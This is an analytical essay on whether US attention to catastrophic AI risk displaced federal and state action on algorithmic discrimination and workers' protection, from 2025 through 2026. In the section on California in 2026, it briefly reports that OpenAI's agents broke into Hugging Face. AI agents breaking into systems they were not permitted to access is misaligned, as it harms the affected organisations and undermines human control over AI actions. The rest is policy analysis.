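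In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered onerous. He also asked for a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety rules in place. He singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, but the order could also be used against state laws that require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. Earlier that year, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That ban would also have applied to both discrimination and catastrophic-risk laws.

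Some legislators have addressed both catastrophic AI risks and present harms. Within six weeks in the autumn of 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced bills to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control, to keep AI companions away from children, and to make employers report layoffs caused by AI. Concern about one AI risk may have increased his concern about the others. But introducing a bill takes a senator little effort. Time for debates and votes is much scarcer, and the fact that he introduced all three bills doesn't show which would have received it.

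### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord is legally weaker than the reporting duty Trump had revoked, but it goes further on outside auditors, which Biden's order did not require developers to hire. The reported terms include no specific commitment on discrimination or jobs. An auditor could still examine a model for bias if the company chose to cover bias in its internal controls.

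### Whether frontier risk displaced civil rights

| Date | Action | Frontier-risk rules | Present-harm rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Revocation of Biden's order, then Order 14179 | Lost the reporting duty | Lost instructions on civil rights, workers and privacy |
| April 2025 | Order on disparate impact | No change | Weaker federal enforcement against discrimination |
| May 2025 | Take It Down Act | No change | New crime and removal duty for intimate images |
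| July 2025 | Action plan and "woke AI" order | Support for testing, with no general duty on developers | Less guidance on equity and misinformation, new neutrality terms for federal suppliers |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | State disclosure laws exposed | State discrimination laws exposed |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary commitments | No specific commitments reported |

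The losses of January 2025 are hard to explain as displacement. The same order removed both the reporting duty and civil rights from federal policy, so civil rights did not gain when the duty ended. Trump's opposition to equity programmes and to burdens on industry was reason enough to cancel both, regardless of any warnings about extinction. The disparate-impact order came three months later, when federal policy on frontier risk was close to its weakest, so frontier risk was not crowding out attention to discrimination.

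Events since July 2025 look more like what the critics feared, because the White House has taken up frontier risk again but not protection against discrimination. This would be displacement only if the administration had been ready to act on biased software and then dropped the idea in favour of the accord. But it had told agencies to retreat from disparate-impact cases 17 months before the accord, so people whom biased software turned down would almost certainly have been no better off without the accord.

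The critics are right that federal policy now favours frontier risk over civil rights, but politics is a likelier explanation than competition for officials' attention. It also fits the change in the American AI institute's remit, which kept work on weapons because it counted as national security and dropped work on fairness.

Displacement in Congress is more plausible. Legislators may feel less pressure to pass an AI law now that the largest companies have promised to police themselves, and a broad law might have included protections for workers or limits on hiring software. In that case the accord would have held back action on present harms. It would also have held back binding rules on frontier risk, so the companies would benefit most. The best evidence would be a bill covering both kinds of risk that lost its sponsors or its place on the calendar after 29 September.

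### What the wider body of federal documents covers

Federal policy also includes bills, agency guidance and standards, too many for one person to read easily. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a language model to classify such documents by the risks they cover. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) began with more than 950 documents, and a 2026 CSET publication with the same title announced an expansion to more than 1,000. Most are US federal documents.

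According to CSET, the researchers first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then scored each document from one to three on each of 24 risks. A one meant the document did not mention the risk, a two meant it mentioned the risk briefly, and a three meant it set out clear measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

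The risks that appear in the most documents are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The risks that appear in the fewest are the welfare of AI systems, dangers from AI agents interacting with one another, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power, and environmental harm. Loss of privacy and environmental harm are both present harms, but they are near opposite ends of the ranking, so the ranking doesn't separate present harms from catastrophic risks.

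*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows the risks closest to the dispute and the most covered risk.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
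| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 |

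Dangerous capabilities appear in about 40% more documents than discrimination does. The gap almost disappears among documents with detailed measures, where 40 cover dangerous capabilities and 37 cover discrimination. Job loss gets very little attention, but so does the possibility that an AI system pursues its own goals, which is the fear behind most talk of losing control. Hung and colleagues suggest that inequality and jobs get little coverage because it is hard to agree on who should gain and who should lose. Agreement on those questions would be hard even if nobody had ever warned of extinction.

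The categories don't exactly match the terms of the dispute. "Dangerous capabilities" includes political persuasion as well as weapons development. The category on inequality and jobs covers bad working conditions as well as automation, so fewer than 36 documents may deal with job loss itself. The appendix also swaps the definitions of the fraud and weapons categories, so it is unclear which appears in 160 documents and which in 112.

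Hung and colleagues also counted how many documents mention each economic sector. National security appears in 415 of the 684, and finance and insurance in only 93, although the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave finance the highest vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks. Someone treated unfairly by lending software would therefore find little help in policy written specifically for AI. But the collection mostly leaves out the many general laws that banks already have to follow.

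The count would also omit discrimination laws that don't mention AI, such as the Civil Rights Act, even though that act applies to employers who use software. Legislators may write fewer AI documents on discrimination partly because they think older laws already forbid it. Each document also counts equally, so a bill that never became law has as much weight as a major executive order.

The classifications are uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the language model tended to over-attribute, crediting documents with covering a risk when they only contained language about governance. It advises readers to treat the scores as broad patterns. The test covered only six documents, and according to the initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, a systematic validation study was still under way. If the model over-attributes more for one risk than for another, the true gap between dangerous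 capabilities and discrimination could be larger or smaller than 36 documents.

"Governance failure", meaning rules and oversight that can't keep up with AI, is the least reliable category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the results, says the model did not understand the term well enough for the researchers to use the category's high ranking. Hung and colleagues still report it as the second most covered risk, with 267 documents. Their scoring rules exclude documents that describe oversight without explaining how it might fail, but the exclusion works only if the model applies it correctly.

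None of these figures can show crowding out, because they combine six years into a single total. Researchers could run a better test by counting the archive's new documents on discrimination year by year and checking whether the number fell after the spring of 2023. They would need to separate 2023 and 2024 from 2025, when Trump's change of policy could have reduced the number for reasons unrelated to talk of catastrophe.

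## US state bills

Congress has passed few laws on AI, so state legislatures have written most of the American AI rules that bind private companies. Unlike federal policy, states can also be compared with each other. Legislators in all fifty states heard the same warnings about extinction, but only California, New York and Illinois have passed broad laws on frontier risk. If frontier bills crowd out bills on discrimination and jobs, bills on discrimination and jobs should do worse in these three states than elsewhere.

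### How many bills, and on what

Organisations that track state AI bills reach different totals because they count different things. MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for its clients, includes any bill related to AI, such as those on study committees, self-driving cars and face recognition (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*). The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) also counts broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data protection nonprofit, counts only bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI. It leaves out changes to criminal law and bills on elections, which excludes many deepfake bills (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025, *The State of State AI*).

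| Tracker | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI | 635 introduced, 99 enacted | 1,208 introduced, 145 enacted | 1,561 introduced by March |
| NCSL | AI bills on all subjects | More than 400 tracked | More than 1,200 tracked | – |
| FPF | Bills that could affect private companies | – | 210 introduced, 20 passed by October | – |
| New York University | AI laws, without those on data centres | – | 159 enacted | 109 enacted by 1 July |

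A dash means there is no comparable figure. NCSL's numbers come from its *Legislatures Focused on AI in 2024* and from a briefing to Arizona legislators that Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* summarises. The university's numbers come from Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. MultiState's 2026 figure is second-hand, from Longterm Wiki. No tracker appears to have published full-year totals by subject for 2026.

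Few state AI bills concern frontier models. In FPF's 2025 count, bills on frontier and other foundation models made up 2.9% of the total, and bills in a separate AI safety category made up 5.4%. High-risk AI, the category closest to discrimination, made up 11.7%, employment 9.6% and chatbots 3.8%. Even if every AI safety bill dealt with catastrophe, frontier risk would account for 8.3% of the bills, compared with 21.3% for high-risk AI and employment combined. NCSL's list of subjects for 2025, which Gluck and colleagues reproduce, has no category for frontier models.

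The counts for other years are less complete. MultiState's *AI Legislation, By The Numbers* found 297 deepfake bills partway through 2024, and Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024) found 20 bills on automated decisions, three of which covered only hiring. In 2026 legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*.

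The laws legislators enacted look different from the bills they introduced. The next table combines the trackers with the list of laws in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | None | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| Broad rules against discrimination | Colorado SB 205 | None | None, and Colorado replaced SB 205 |
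| AI in employment | Illinois HB 3773 | None | Colorado SB 189, Connecticut SB 5, California SB 947 |
| Deepfakes | 25 of the first 40 AI laws | 67 of 144 AI laws | No full-year count |
| Companion chatbots | None | California and New York | 14 laws by 1 July |

Nearly half of the AI laws that states passed in 2025 dealt with deepfakes. States also passed their first laws on frontier AI that year. Most deepfake laws punish the person who makes or spreads a fake and place no duty on the company that built the software. Only 28 of the 144 state AI laws passed in 2025 placed duties on private developers or users of AI, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*.

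In 2025 state legislators introduced about four times as many high-risk bills as frontier bills, yet two states passed frontier laws and none passed a general law against algorithmic discrimination. Nineteen of the high-risk bills never got past introduction. Brennen, who directs the New York University centre that counted the bills, describes 2026 as the year of a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

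Critics would predict that result, but if other AI subjects took legislators' time away from discrimination bills, they were more probably children's safety and electricity prices, which are also present concerns, than frontier risk. By 1 July 2026 states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, at least six on health insurers' use of AI and 28 on data centres. Only Illinois had passed a new frontier bill.

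Federal pressure may have strengthened that preference. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted rules on child safety and data centres. Brennen suggests that this made legislators more willing to act on those subjects, though both would have attracted attention anyway. In Virginia, the federal threat to withhold broadband money made legislators more cautious about AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

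### California from 2024 to 2025

California has had the longest fight over frontier risk. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors if their models cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Swoboda and colleagues contrasted the veto with the deepfake bills he signed. He approved more than a dozen AI bills that month, including some on watermarks and training data, according to PwC's *Surge of California laws alters AI regulatory landscape*. CSET's *California’s Approach to AI Governance* counts 18 AI laws for 2024.

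Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, saying that it regulated models by size regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. His argument was about where AI does harm, so the veto doesn't seem to show that talk of catastrophe crowded out attention to present harms.

One bill on present harms failed in that session. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination. She narrowed it to employment near the end of the session, but the Senate never held a final vote. Business groups opposed both her bill and Wiener's SB 1047. The legislature votes on hundreds of bills in the last weeks of a session, so SB 1047 probably didn't take up the time needed for a vote on AB 2930. It may have drawn away some of the attention of legislators who follow technology, but voting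 records wouldn't show that.

The 2025 session fits the critics' account better. Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, while the main bills on workers and discrimination failed:

- SB 7 would have made employers tell workers about automated decision systems and limited how employers could use them. It passed both chambers, and Newsom vetoed it.
- AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's new bill on discrimination, would have required disclosures, a right to opt out and outside audits. It passed only the Assembly.
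- SB 420 would have required impact assessments and a right to appeal against automated decisions. It passed only the Senate.

The burden each bill imposed explains these results at least as well as its subject does. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements, and most of its rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Venable's *State AI Laws Continue Evolving in 2025* (2025) describes SB 53's main duties as disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection. AB 1018 would have affected employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals across the state, so it had far more potential opponents.

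Newsom treated children's safety the same way. He vetoed AB 1064, a strict bill on children's use of chatbots, but signed the milder SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to remind users that they are talking to software and to have a plan for conversations about suicide. No milder bill on discrimination passed in 2025, although California's privacy agency wrote rules that give people notice of significant automated decisions and some rights to refuse or appeal them.

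### California in September 2026

The next session is a harder test for the critics because it ended soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when alarm about loss of control was unusually high. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells an audit of compliance with California's AI laws will have to register with the state and follow independence rules, such as a ban on evaluating their own earlier work. Auditors may also seek a higher level of approval as "independent verification organizations".

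Neither law requires AI companies to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out, but an audit can help a company limit its legal liability for harm. Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier companies and of a government-verified "kill switch".

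Newsom signed bills protecting workers and children in the same month. On 10 September he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. On 30 September he signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers from relying on software alone to fire or discipline workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and the business group CalChamber led the opposition, arguing that the bill's definitions were too broad, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Another new law requires 60 days' notice when AI causes layoffs of at least 50 employees, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*.

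A worker bill succeeded at the height of concern about rogue AI, a year after Newsom had vetoed a similar one. If SB 53 crowded out SB 7 in 2025, the effect lasted about a year. Bills on present harms might have done even better without that concern, since fewer than half of the 96 AI bills MultiState followed in the 2026 session passed both chambers. But Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*, and most of those concerned privacy, children, workers or consumers.

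The same legislators often write both kinds of bill. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* and FPF's list of bills together show that Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both SB 7 and SB 813, and that Bauer-Kahan wrote both AB 1018 and AB 1405. Bauer-Kahan had less time for AB 1018, her discrimination bill, while she was working on AB 1405's register of auditors. But AB 1018 relied on outside audits, so the register would make it easier to enforce if it became law.

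### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. In the same session, the state Senate passed S 1169, but the Assembly did not. That bill would have banned high-risk systems that discriminate or that had not passed an independent audit. Job applicants in New York City already had some protection, because the city has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023.

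In 2026 New York's legislators turned mostly to narrower present harms. They passed bills on companion chatbots, AI-generated content, personalised prices and AI's effect on employment, along with a five-year moratorium on AI toys for children. On 28 October Hochul signed a law that forbids chatbots to flatter children, encourage secrecy or claim to have emotions. She signed it amid growing warnings about existential risk, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). The warnings didn't stop her, though her re-election campaign and lawsuits over chatbots gave her other reasons to sign.

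Illinois is the clearest case of a state with both kinds of law. HB 3773, passed in 2024, forbids employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025) lists its effective date as January 2026. In May 2026, legislators passed SB 315, which imposes the duties in the California and New York frontier laws and also requires yearly audits. SB 315 did not repeal or delay HB 3773.

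| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, risk assessment, incident reports | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly outside audits | Audits from January 2028 |
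| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | No discriminatory use of AI, notice to workers | January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 205 | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk assessments, notice | Never took effect |
| Colorado SB 189 | Developers and users of decision software | Documentation, notice, human review | January 2027 |

AI Law Tracker lists the RAISE Act's start date. By the measures set out earlier, the frontier laws are not obviously stronger than HB 3773. SB 53 mainly requires a few rich companies to publish and follow their own plans, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A repeated violation of the RAISE Act can cost $3 million. HB 3773 imposes fewer procedures, but it covers thousands of employers, forbids the harm itself, and lets an injured worker complain to the state's human-rights department and then sue.

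### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado had the broadest US law on algorithmic discrimination, and it failed even though no frontier AI law was competing with it. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, SB 205, in May 2024. It would have required companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Only the attorney general could have enforced it.

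When Polis signed the bill, he told legislators that it might hamper innovation, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law*. In August 2025, legislators met in a special session and delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, and Polis set up a working group to rewrite it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the duty to avoid unequal treatment or results forced it to express the state's opinions. The federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

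Later that month a judge suspended enforcement, after the attorney general had joined the other parties in asking for a pause. On 14 May Polis signed SB 189, which repealed and replaced the old law before anyone had enforced it. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* gives the full sequence. The Senate had approved the bill 34 to 1, and its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the original.

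SB 189 removes the special duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination but keeps some protections. Under draft rules from the attorney general, companies would have to tell people about software that influences important decisions, explain bad outcomes and offer meaningful human review. Ordinary discrimination law still applies. According to a slide presentation from the law firm FKKS, the new act divides liability under that law between developers and users based on a system's intended use. A rejected job applicant would therefore learn more than she does now, but the company would not have to check for bias before rejecting her.

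Business opposition, the governor's doubts and federal hostility to disparate-impact rules explain this outcome. None of the main participants argued that Colorado should focus on extinction risk instead.

### Discrimination bills with and without frontier laws

Colorado could be unusual, so the table compares it with other states that considered broad bills on automated decisions. It uses FPF's record of bills, and the Colorado and Texas histories come from the National Law Review and MultiState.

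| State | Frontier law by the end of 2025 | Broad bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | AB 1018 and SB 420 | Each passed one chamber in 2025 |
| New York | Yes | S 1169 | Passed one chamber in 2025 |
| Virginia | No | HB 2094 | Passed both chambers in 2025, but the governor vetoed it |
| Connecticut | No | SB 2 | A weaker version passed only the Senate in 2025 |
| Texas | No | HB 149 | Became law in 2025 after losing most duties on companies |
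| Colorado | No | SB 205 | Delayed in 2025 and replaced in 2026 |

Broad protections against discrimination failed or shrank in all six states, including the four with no frontier AI law. Texas's final law forbids deliberate discrimination, but MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) notes that unequal results alone can't prove intent.

Gluck and colleagues found the same trend in a mid-2025 survey for the law firm Debevoise, *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What’s Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025). They reported that every comprehensive state bill apart from Colorado's law had stalled, been vetoed or lost much of its content. They attribute the retreat to opposition from industry and free-market groups, who warned that broad rules would stifle innovation and compared them to the EU AI Act.

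Six states are too few to rule out a smaller effect. California and New York are among the states most willing to regulate technology, and without frontier bills they might have passed discrimination bills like those that failed elsewhere. Virginia's discrimination bill also got one step further than theirs. But discrimination bills can clearly fail without a frontier law, and the forces that defeated them in Virginia and Colorado were also present in California and New York.

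Connecticut legislated on both present harms and catastrophic risk in 2026. It required employers to tell applicants when they use AI, and it protected whistleblowers at frontier companies. It did not adopt the risk assessments or incident reports in the California and New York laws. Both measures were modest, which again suggests that legislators were avoiding heavy duties on companies for either kind of harm.

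### What companies supported and fought

Some critics believe AI companies talk about catastrophe to protect the products they already sell. If they are right, we would expect companies to support or at least tolerate bills on frontier AI while fighting bills on workers and discrimination.

In 2024 the largest AI companies mostly didn't support SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A cynic could reply that companies gain most from talk about extinction that never leads to a law. That may be true, but then neither supporting nor opposing a frontier bill would be evidence against the theory that companies encourage such talk for their own benefit.

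By 2026 the companies were behaving more as the critics describe. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 despite its compulsory audits. According to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up advocacy group Engine, OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that a few large states set a standard that the rest of the country follows. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that technology lobbyists were giving up on blocking state laws and asking for consistent ones instead.

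Companies that sell one model in fifty states have an obvious reason to want this, whether or not it also draws legislators' attention away from discrimination. Some also suspect that frontier rules help large companies against smaller rivals. Anthropic replies that its proposals would not burden start-ups because they apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Musk comes closest to fitting the pattern. He said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, and less than two years later his company xAI sued to stop Colorado's discrimination law. But the lawsuit's arguments were based on free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection, not catastrophic risk. Musk could hold both positions because he fears extinction and dislikes equality rules, as the Trump administration's record suggests some officials do.

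Business associations have been more even-handed in their opposition. CalChamber opposed SB 1047 and later SB 947. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, released a report in December 2026 on bills covering safety, chatbots, watermarks and digital replicas. According to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), the association thinks such bills often define their terms too broadly and create too much liability, and it wants a consistent national approach, with no exception for rules on catastrophe.

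Election spending is further evidence of this. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million. MultiState reports that the fund failed to defeat candidates who favour regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. People with large stakes in AI companies were paying to defeat an author of a frontier AI law while one of those companies was about to endorse another such law.

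Official lobbying records aren't detailed enough to show how hard each company fought. In California, a company's quarterly report lists the bills it lobbied on and its total spending, but not its position or its spending on each bill. Letters to legislative committees do record positions, and comparing OpenAI's or Google's letters on AB 1018 with their letters on SB 53 would be a fairer test than relying on the public statements both sides usually cite.

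### The vote on a moratorium

House Republicans proposed the ten-year ban on state and local AI laws that the Senate removed from the 2025 budget bill. The ban would have covered laws aimed specifically at AI but not general ones, such as privacy and consumer-protection statutes. An Illinois worker, for example, could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law but not under the new AI rules. Leading technology companies supported the ban and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general opposed it, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025).

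The proposal fits poorly with the corporate version of the distraction argument. A company that wanted legislators to think about extinction instead of discrimination would have tried to exempt frontier laws from the ban. The companies that supported the ban were willing to have it block both frontier laws and laws on AI discrimination.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write that the ban's dramatic collapse returned attention to the states. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove it, was worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. California and New York enacted their frontier AI laws within the next six months. Concern about present harms thus helped states keep the power to regulate catastrophic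 risk. This is a form of crowding in, but critics dispute the reverse effect, that talk of catastrophe increases attention to present harms.

The vote is weaker evidence that the two camps worked together. Both stood to lose from the ban, so they had reason to oppose it without coordinating. Many senators also objected to the federal government overriding the states, whatever the subject.

SB 1047 is better evidence of cooperation. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored it together with Encode Justice, a youth group that had also campaigned on bias and deepfakes, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members worry about digital copies of themselves, urged Newsom to sign it. These groups could have worked on a present harm instead of a bill on catastrophe, but they gained allies for later campaigns. It would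 be useful to know whether the safety groups lobbied in turn for AB 1018 or the No Robo Bosses Act, since a one-way alliance would support the critics.
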